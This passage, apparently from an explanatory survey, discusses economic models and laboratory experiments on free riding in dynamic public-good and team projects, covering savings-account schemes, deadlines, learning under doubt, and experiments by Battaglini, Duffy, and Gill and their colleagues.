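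Cvitanić and Georgiadis prove that no scheme of this kind can be efficient if it always pays out everything in the account. The participants must also resist the temptation to share the surplus when the account is paid out.

Cvitanić and Georgiadis also describe a version that depends on the date and needs no cash if the project stays on schedule. The dictionary's authors pay only when it is ahead of schedule, and the prize shrinks if it is late. In the example, each gets 20 for finishing on the efficient date, about 15.6 for finishing a year later, and nothing after a delay of about three and a half years. If progress is random, this version balances the budget only on average, so a wealthy outsider has to cover the shortfalls and take the surpluses. Some companies use arrangements that resemble parts of these schemes. Start-up founders often accept less than the market wage while they build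 the firm, which works like a payment into the account, and hold shares that pay off when somebody buys it.

### Deadlines

A deadline is much simpler than a savings account. Suppose the publisher will pay nothing after 13.9 years, the efficient completion time. The formulas in *Deadlines and infrequent monitoring in the dynamic provision of public goods* (Georgiadis, 2017) then imply that Ana and Ben finish exactly on time. Their effort rises from 0.66 to 1.66, and each gains about 1.19, which is 95% of the possible gain, compared with 29% without the deadline.

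They still do too much early and too little late, since the efficient path runs from 0.50 to 2.00. Georgiadis's remedy is for them not to look at each other's progress until the deadline. If Ben can't see how much Ana has written, she can't get him to write more later by writing more now, so she spreads her half of the work at the lowest cost. With the right deadline, the efficient path is an equilibrium. Both writing nothing is also an equilibrium, because if Ana expects Ben to write nothing, she would have to do all 30 units herself, at a present cost of 15, for a prize worth 5 today.

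A deadline also has to be believable. If the dictionary is nearly done when time runs out, the publisher and the authors would all rather extend the date than abandon the work, and authors who foresee this will not hurry. Georgiadis suggests that the authors instead agree only on when to count the entries, first at the efficient completion time and then not again for a long time. They can collect the prize only after a count shows that the dictionary is complete, so if it is unfinished at the first count they face a long wait, which neither wants to cause. The agreement works only if they can keep from checking the total between counts.

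### Growing doubt

Effort can fall even when a project yields a benefit only on success. Suppose Ana and Ben are looking for a lost manuscript that may no longer exist. They think there is an 80% chance that it survives, and if it does, each unit of searching has a 10% chance of finding it. After ten fruitless units, the chance that it survives is down to 58%, and after twenty it is 33%. The chance that the next unit succeeds has then fallen from 8% to about 3%, so they have less reason to keep searching.

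Bonatti and Hörner (2011), in *Collaborating*, study teams whose members can't see one another's effort. Free riding makes people work less and put work off. Collaboration declines over time but never stops until the project succeeds, and larger teams take longer to succeed, if they ever do.

Better monitoring doesn't necessarily help here. If Ben can see that Ana has searched hard and found nothing, he becomes more doubtful that there is anything to gain and searches less. Her effort crowds out his, as it did in the garden, but for a different reason. If he can't see her effort, she can't discourage him in this way. Bonatti and Hörner find that deadlines do help, because people who put work off may lose the chance to do it.

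Deadlines can cause problems when people can hide their successes. *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) models partners who contribute to a common project and know privately whether their own efforts have succeeded. Unsuccessful partners free ride when the deadline is far off, and successful partners hide their success when it is close so that the others keep working.

### Separating the causes

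*Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines* (Külpmann, 2025) combines several of these forces in one model. A team works towards a deadline without knowing how much total effort the project needs, though everyone knows how likely each amount is. Members can't see one another's effort and learn only whether the project has succeeded yet. Külpmann identifies three effects in their behaviour.

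Free riding means that the team has never done more in total, at any date, than an efficient team would have done by then.

The past-effort effect is the way work already done changes the chance that the next unit of work will finish the project. If the manuscript is certainly in one of 30 boxes, each empty box raises that chance, from one in 30 at the start to one in ten after 20 boxes. Past work then encourages future work, so each member has a reason to do more early. If the manuscript may not exist, each failure lowers the chance and discourages further work. Bonatti and Hörner's model is of this second kind. In Külpmann's model, effort can fall over time only if past work lowers the chance of success at some point and people discount the future.

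The last-minute rush is an increase in effort just before the deadline. Anyone who succeeds now gives up the chance of succeeding later with other people's help, and little of that chance remains near the deadline. Suppose every unit of search has the same one in 30 chance of success, regardless of past search, and success is worth 20 to each of two people. With the deadline far away and an interest rate of 10%, each works at a steady 0.53. As the deadline approaches, effort rises to 0.67. That final level is the same for a team of any size, because in the last moment nobody can leave the work for others to do later.

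The efficient team also rushes, raising its effort from 1.00 to 1.33 in this example. Külpmann concludes that when nobody knows how much work a project needs, managers should be slow to punish people for leaving work until late. The rush depends on each extra unit of effort costing more than the last, so it doesn't occur in Bonatti and Hörner's model, where every unit costs the same.

A free-riding team's effort at a single moment can exceed the efficient level. This happens in two of Külpmann's examples in which past failure lowers the chance of success. By that moment, the efficient team has searched more, so it has more reason to doubt that there is anything to find. The free-riding team is still hopeful, partly because it has searched so little.

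## What do people do in experiments?

In laboratory experiments, groups build up a shared stock too slowly and leave it too small, as the models predict. But they give much more than the models predict for self-interested people. They build up far less when members can take contributions back out.

### A shared stock in the laboratory

Battaglini and colleagues tested their model of people who divide an income between themselves and a durable public good. They recruited 129 students at Caltech and Columbia and put them in groups of three or five. Students could withdraw contributions in half of the sessions. Groups of three played with the numbers from Ana, Ben and Cal's example. Each person received 20 units a round in groups of three and 16 in groups of five.

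To imitate discounting, the experimenters rolled an eight-sided die after each round and ended the game if it came up one or two, so each round had a 75% chance of leading to another. For someone who cares about average earnings, this has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.75. After each round, students saw how much each member of their group had given. Everyone played ten games, each with a new randomly assigned group.

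| | Median stock after about ten rounds | Markov equilibrium | Efficient path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, reversible | 16 | 7.11 | 576 |
| Five people, reversible | 26 | 5.54 | 800 |
| Three people, irreversible | 306 | 43.6 | 576 |
| Five people, irreversible | 350 | 42.2 | 800 |

The reversible groups ended close to the equilibrium in which people respond only to the stock. The irreversible groups built seven or eight times as much as that equilibrium predicts, but only about half of the efficient stock.

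Few games lasted long enough to show where the stock would settle, since only about one in 13 reaches a tenth round. The long-run figures for reversible contributions come from 11 groups of three and six groups of five. The effect of reversibility doesn't depend on these few groups. Groups with irreversible contributions had a larger stock than groups with reversible ones in each of the first ten rounds, and the difference was statistically significant every time (p < 0.01).

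Theory does not settle the direction of this effect, because people may be able to deter defection by threatening to draw down a reversible stock. Battaglini and colleagues calculate that this threat could have supported a stock of 520 in groups of three with a reversible stock. Those groups ended with 16, so they did not sustain cooperation this way.

The size of the stock is a poor guide to how much money the groups lost. Based on the average gifts and stocks in each round, a member of a three-person group with irreversible contributions could expect to earn about 210 units per game, compared with 230 on the efficient path, 158 in the Markov equilibrium and 80 if nobody gives. The students therefore got nearly nine tenths of the possible gain over giving nothing, with about half of the efficient stock. The rest of the stock would have added relatively little to their earnings, and many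 games ended before anyone could have benefited from it. Members of three-person groups with reversible contributions could expect to earn about 150 units, which gave them a little under half of the possible gain.

### Giving falls from round to round

The median gift fell in all four versions of the game.

| Median gift per person | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
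| Three people, reversible | 10 | 5 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Five people, reversible | 11 | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Three people, irreversible | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Five people, irreversible | 14 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 3 |

When contributions are reversible, each member of a group of three would in equilibrium give 2.4 units in the first round and nothing afterwards. The students gave about four times as much and then took much of it back. The median stock in these groups rose to 39.5 after two rounds, then fell to 20 after the third and 11 after the fifth. In groups of five, the median fell from 67 to 34 between the second and third rounds. With reversible contributions, withdrawals made up 28% of decisions in groups of three and 36% in groups of five.

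When students could not withdraw contributions, their generous early giving stayed in the stock. After two rounds, the median stock was 92 in groups of three and 114 in groups of five. In the Markov equilibrium, nobody gives once the stock passes 64, so typical groups were still giving from the third round on, when equilibrium contributions would have been zero.

Falling effort was weak evidence of free riding in Ana and Ben's garden, but it is much stronger evidence here, because an efficient group of three would contribute its whole income for nine rounds. In the eighth round, the median student gave 5 of 20 units, far less than the efficient amount.

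The irreversible groups built larger stocks in their last five games than in their first five, which took them further from the equilibrium, so repeating the game did not lead them to free ride. In the reversible groups, experience made almost no difference.

Groups of five also built more than groups of three, although the model predicts that they build slightly less. The difference was statistically significant in only about half of the rounds.

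Battaglini and colleagues compare their results with those of ordinary one-round games that students play repeatedly. In those games, contributions typically start at 40% to 60% of the optimal level and fall to between 10% and 20% after ten repetitions. By comparison, the reversible groups ended with about 2% of the efficient stock and the irreversible groups with about 50%. The comparison is loose because it sets contributions in a single round against a stock built up over many rounds.

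### Do people respond to the stock?

To find out whether students responded only to the stock, Battaglini and colleagues ran a one-round version of the reversible game with 54 other students. The payment for the final stock included the value the stock would have had in later rounds if everyone had followed the Markov equilibrium. Students therefore had the same incentives to give as in the long game, except that nobody could reward or punish anyone afterwards. Each student played 40 of these one-round games, with starting stocks from 0 to 35.

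For starting stocks between 5 and 20, gifts in the one-round version did not differ significantly from those in the long game. At the extremes, people gave more in the long game. With an empty stock, members of three-person groups gave 9.5 units on average in the long game and 6.5 in the one-round version. With a stock of 35, they added 4.2 units each in the long game but withdrew 7.5 in the one-round version. In groups of five, the only difference significant at the 5% level was at a stock of 30.

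Attempts to win cooperation later could explain only part of the early generosity. In groups of three, students gave 6.5 even when there was no later round, while the equilibrium gift at an empty stock is 2.4. More than half of their excess giving in the long game therefore needs another explanation, such as kindness or confusion. In groups of five, the share is nearly three quarters.

The large gap at a stock of 35 is harder to interpret because the observations from the long game come from only 18 of its 110 three-person groups, and a group had to be unusually cooperative to build that much. In the one-round version the experimenters chose the starting stock, so a high stock doesn't mean the group was unusually generous.

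The one-round version therefore gives a cleaner measure of how people react to a larger stock. Across the whole range, each extra unit of stock led each student to give about 0.40 units less in groups of three and 0.27 less in groups of five, compared with 0.33 and 0.20 under the equilibrium rule. If students had behaved the same way in every round, earlier gifts would have crowded out later ones at least as strongly as in the theory.

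### Do people hold back because of it?

Intertemporal free riding also requires people to foresee such reactions and give less today because of them. The one-round version cannot test this because the experimenters built the others' later reactions into its payoffs.

The first round of the long game is more informative because nobody in the group had given anything yet, so the students could differ only in what they expected. In groups of three, the average first gift was 9.8 units when contributions were reversible and 13.1 when they were not. In groups of five, it was 9.5 and 11.2. These gaps of 3.3 and 1.7 were about two thirds as large as the equilibrium gaps of 4.7 and 2.7. The model was badly wrong about how much students would give, but its predictions of how much the possibility of withdrawals would reduce giving were much closer.

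Students in reversible groups could later take back part of what they gave, which on its own should make giving less risky. They most likely gave less because they expected the others to withdraw. They may have learned to expect this from earlier games instead of working it out in advance, but people in real groups learn from experience too.

Lee and colleagues found the opposite effect in a repeated public goods game. Irreversibility lowered contributions in the early periods, and if one of two players gave less than the other at the start, the gap lasted. One possible reason is that irreversibility protects a generous person's contribution from others but also stops that person from pulling back if a partner gives little. The protection matters most in Battaglini and colleagues' game, where others can consume what you put in. When the main danger is a stingy partner, people may prefer to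 start low and see how much the partner gives.

### Responding to what others gave

Students also responded to how others behaved. Battaglini and colleagues estimated that, for a given stock, when the group's average gift in the previous round was one unit higher, members gave about 1.3 or 1.4 units more in the irreversible groups and 0.2 or 0.3 more in the reversible ones. Members gave less after a round in which gifts had been very unequal, especially in the reversible groups. This looks like punishment of people who shirk, although students couldn't target a particular person because giving less hurts the whole group.

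The group's average includes the student's own last gift, so habit could explain some of this pattern. Battaglini and colleagues therefore looked at how each student responded to the other members' gifts alone. They classed 54% of the students as conditional cooperators, who give more after others have given more. Another 14% gave generously and 15% gave little, whatever the others did, and the remaining 18% fitted none of these types. Conditional cooperators made up 79% of students in the irreversible groups but only 27% in the reversible ones. Battaglini and colleagues have no good explanation for this difference.

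Conditional giving could account for the large stocks in the irreversible groups. If people give equal amounts and stop when anyone falls short, the condition for benefits that level off caps the stock where λ = 1/(1 + δ(n − 1)). With the experiment's parameters, λ is 8/√g, so the cap is 400 for three people and 1,024 for five. The observed stocks of 306 and 350 are below these caps but far above the 64 that people would reach if their giving depended only on the stock.

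Even so, self-interest probably doesn't fully explain the contributions. Four groups of three played on to a seventeenth round, and their median stock was 496, more than the threat to stop giving could support. People may like to return kindness, and a student who does so behaves much like one following a careful strategy.

Although conduct seems to have mattered a lot, the reversible groups could not keep a large stock. To explain this, Battaglini and colleagues point to an experiment by Vespa on the use of a shared resource, in which people could sometimes cooperate when they had two actions but not when they had three. Students who could give or withdraw many amounts may have found it too hard to agree on what counted as a defection and how to respond to it.

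### One round or four

Duffy and colleagues tested the two explanations of gradual giving proposed by Schelling and by Marx and Matthews. They used the 12-chip project, which three people with six chips each can complete in equilibrium only if they have four rounds and a benefit jump. In four versions of the game, students had either one round or four, with or without the jump. In a fifth, they had four rounds and no jump, and learned what the others had given only after the game ended.

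The experiment involved 300 students from two universities in Pittsburgh, 60 for each version. Everyone played 15 games with changing partners.

| Average chips given per group | All 15 games | First five games | Last five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, with the jump | 3.02 | 4.44 | 1.83 |
| Four rounds, with the jump | 6.51 | 8.43 | 4.97 |
| One round, no jump | 2.65 | 4.23 | 1.29 |
| Four rounds, no jump | 5.16 | 7.24 | 3.25 |
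| Four rounds, no jump, no feedback | 4.15 | 6.10 | 2.52 |

People contributed about twice as much in total over four rounds as in one, with or without the jump. In both cases, every four-round session raised more than every one-round session. With four sessions of each kind, a comparison of sessions can't give a stronger result (p = 0.014).

Most groups still fell well short of 12 chips. With four rounds and the jump, 38 of 300 groups completed the project, and without the jump, 18 did. In the one-round games, only one of 600 groups did. Students also gave less as they gained experience, so they were not learning to play the equilibrium in which everyone gives a chip per round.

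### The jump made little difference

Going from one round to four raised contributions by about 3.5 chips with the jump and 2.5 without it, but Duffy and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the two increases were equal.

The jump should matter most in the last round, when it is the only reason for a selfish person to give. In groups that had collected at least 6 chips but had not finished, last-round gifts averaged 0.38 chips with the jump and 0.30 without it. Among groups with at least 9 chips, the figures were 0.41 and 0.38. Neither difference was significant.

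Duffy and colleagues suggest two reasons. The equilibrium requires people to reason backwards from the last round, and other experiments have found little evidence that people can do this for more than one or two steps. A student who does work it out also has to believe that the other two have done the same and expect the same one of several equilibria.

Four rounds raised giving even without the jump that Marx and Matthews's theory requires. This is stronger evidence against the theory than the low completion rate, which alone would not count against it because the theory also allows groups to give nothing.

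### Feedback made little difference either

Schelling's small tests of good faith would work without a jump, but people would need to see what the others do. Students who could see the total responded to it. In the four-round game without a jump, they gave in 34% of cases after the others had given something in the previous round, and in 9% after the others had given nothing. With the jump, the figures were 38% and 14%. Without feedback, students could not tell the two situations apart, and the figures were 21% and 17%.

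Hiding the contributions lowered the group average from 5.16 chips to 4.15, a difference that was at most weakly significant (p = 0.10). The groups without feedback still gave more than the one-round groups, although the two games are equivalent for a selfish player. Feedback also did not clearly raise gifts in the first round, when a small gift would be most useful for testing how the others respond.

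Something other than trust must therefore explain at least part of the increase. Duffy and colleagues propose that people sometimes give by mistake or on a whim, and that four rounds offer them four times as many chances to do so. If someone intends to give nothing, a mistake can only raise the total.

A rough calculation shows that error could be enough to explain the gap between 2.65 and 4.15 chips. Without feedback, students gave in about 17% of cases even when the others had just given nothing. Three people have 12 chances to give in four rounds, nine more than in one. If each extra chance produced a one-chip gift 17% of the time, the group would collect about 1.5 more chips, which is the size of the gap. The match is partly luck, because gifts could be larger than one chip and students may have given for reasons other than error.

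These results show that neither the jump nor feedback is necessary for four rounds to raise giving, but either may still increase it. In the four-round game, giving was 1.35 chips higher with the jump and 1.0 chips higher with feedback, but four sessions per version are too few to measure effects of that size reliably. Duffy and colleagues add that feedback might matter more if people had 60 small tokens instead of six chips, since they could then send more precise signals.

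### Projects that pay at the end

Choi, Gale and Kariv (2008), in *Sequential equilibrium in monotone games*, studied games in which players can commit themselves step by step but can't reverse what they have done. Such games have so many equilibria that the theory predicts little unless one narrows them down. Several features of the symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium fitted what people did. A quantal response model, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best, also produced behaviour that resembled theirs. This model is a more systematic version of the idea that mistakes keep people giving.

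Duffy and colleagues cite an earlier paper from 2006, by the same three researchers, on a public good that requires a minimum total contribution. It also found that people contributed more when they could give over time than when they had to give all at once.

Models of projects that pay only on completion predict that effort rises towards the end. Effort did not rise this way in Duffy and colleagues' experiment, but their project paid something for every chip as well as a bonus on completion (the "jump"). In the four-round game with the jump, the share of students who gave exactly one chip fell from 32% in the first round to 14% in the last. This is a weak test of the prediction because many groups had fallen too far behind to finish by the last round.

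There is even less evidence on Georgiadis's prediction about how the effect of team size on effort changes as a project nears completion. Battaglini and colleagues compared groups of three and five, but their good yielded benefits from the first unit. Duffy and colleagues used a completion target, but every group had three members. A proper test would vary team size on a project that starts far from completion and record effort at each stage.

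### Investing in a partnership

Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025), in *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, studied how two partners build up something they share, such as tools or a common way of working. They had 606 students at Purdue University play in pairs for three rounds at a time. In each round, each player first decided whether to invest 15 points. Each investment raised the pair's "team skill" by a fixed amount for the rest of the game. Each player then chose between a team task, which paid each of them the current team skill if both chose it, and a safe task that paid 73 points.

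An investment cost 15 points and raised team skill by 2 to 20 points, depending on the game. When it raised skill by 10, investing in the second round earned each player 20 points over the last two rounds, so even a selfish player would invest if both planned to choose the team task. Investing in the last round earned each player only 10 points, so selfish players would stop a round too early, even though investing was still efficient because the pair earned 20 points in total.

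Gill and colleagues found that pairs of students generally invested less than was efficient, though they reached full efficiency in 43% of games. Students invested more when each investment was worth more. Those who were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes were more likely to invest and to choose the team task.

This game also has an efficient equilibrium, in which players punish a failure to invest by refusing to choose the team task. The students still underinvested. As in the reversible groups, people had a threat available but did not use it well enough to get the best outcome.

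The experiment shows that people ignore part of the benefit to others even in a lasting relationship between two people, and that larger private returns reduce the problem. It does not test dynamic crowding out, because a unit of team skill is worth the same however much the pair already has.

### Small groups and small sums

All these students made decisions about small amounts of money. In Battaglini and colleagues' reversible groups of five, 75 units were worth a dollar, so a full round's income came to 21 cents. A chip in Duffy and colleagues' game was worth 10 cents, and giving it away cost the giver 5 cents after the return from the group account. An investment in Gill and colleagues' game cost 12 cents. With such small amounts, being generous, curious or careless cost students little. Some of the giving above equilibrium might disappear if each contribution were a serious expense,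 but none of the three experiments tested this with higher stakes.

The games were also short. Rolling a die to decide whether the game continues makes later rounds less likely, but players don't have to wait long for them. People who must pay for a bridge now and use it in ten years may be more impatient than the students were. Students whose group stopped giving could also start again with other partners a few minutes later, whereas people in a village usually can't change their group.

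In Battaglini and colleagues' experiment, the public good did not depreciate, everyone had the same income and benefits, and groups had at most five members. In models like the garden, larger groups should lose more from crowding out, and differences between members can change who gives at all, so the results may not carry over to thousands of donors or to unequal countries. Battaglini and colleagues list depreciation, the discount factor, and people's preferences and incomes among the things they did not vary.

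These experiments also don't settle Fershtman and Nitzan's original claim that free riding gets worse when people can see the stock. Battaglini and colleagues always showed the stock. Duffy and colleagues hid it in one version and found slightly less giving, but their chips had a constant return, so the model predicts no crowding out even when the stock is visible. A direct test would hide the stock from some groups and show it to others in a game where each new unit is worth less than the last.
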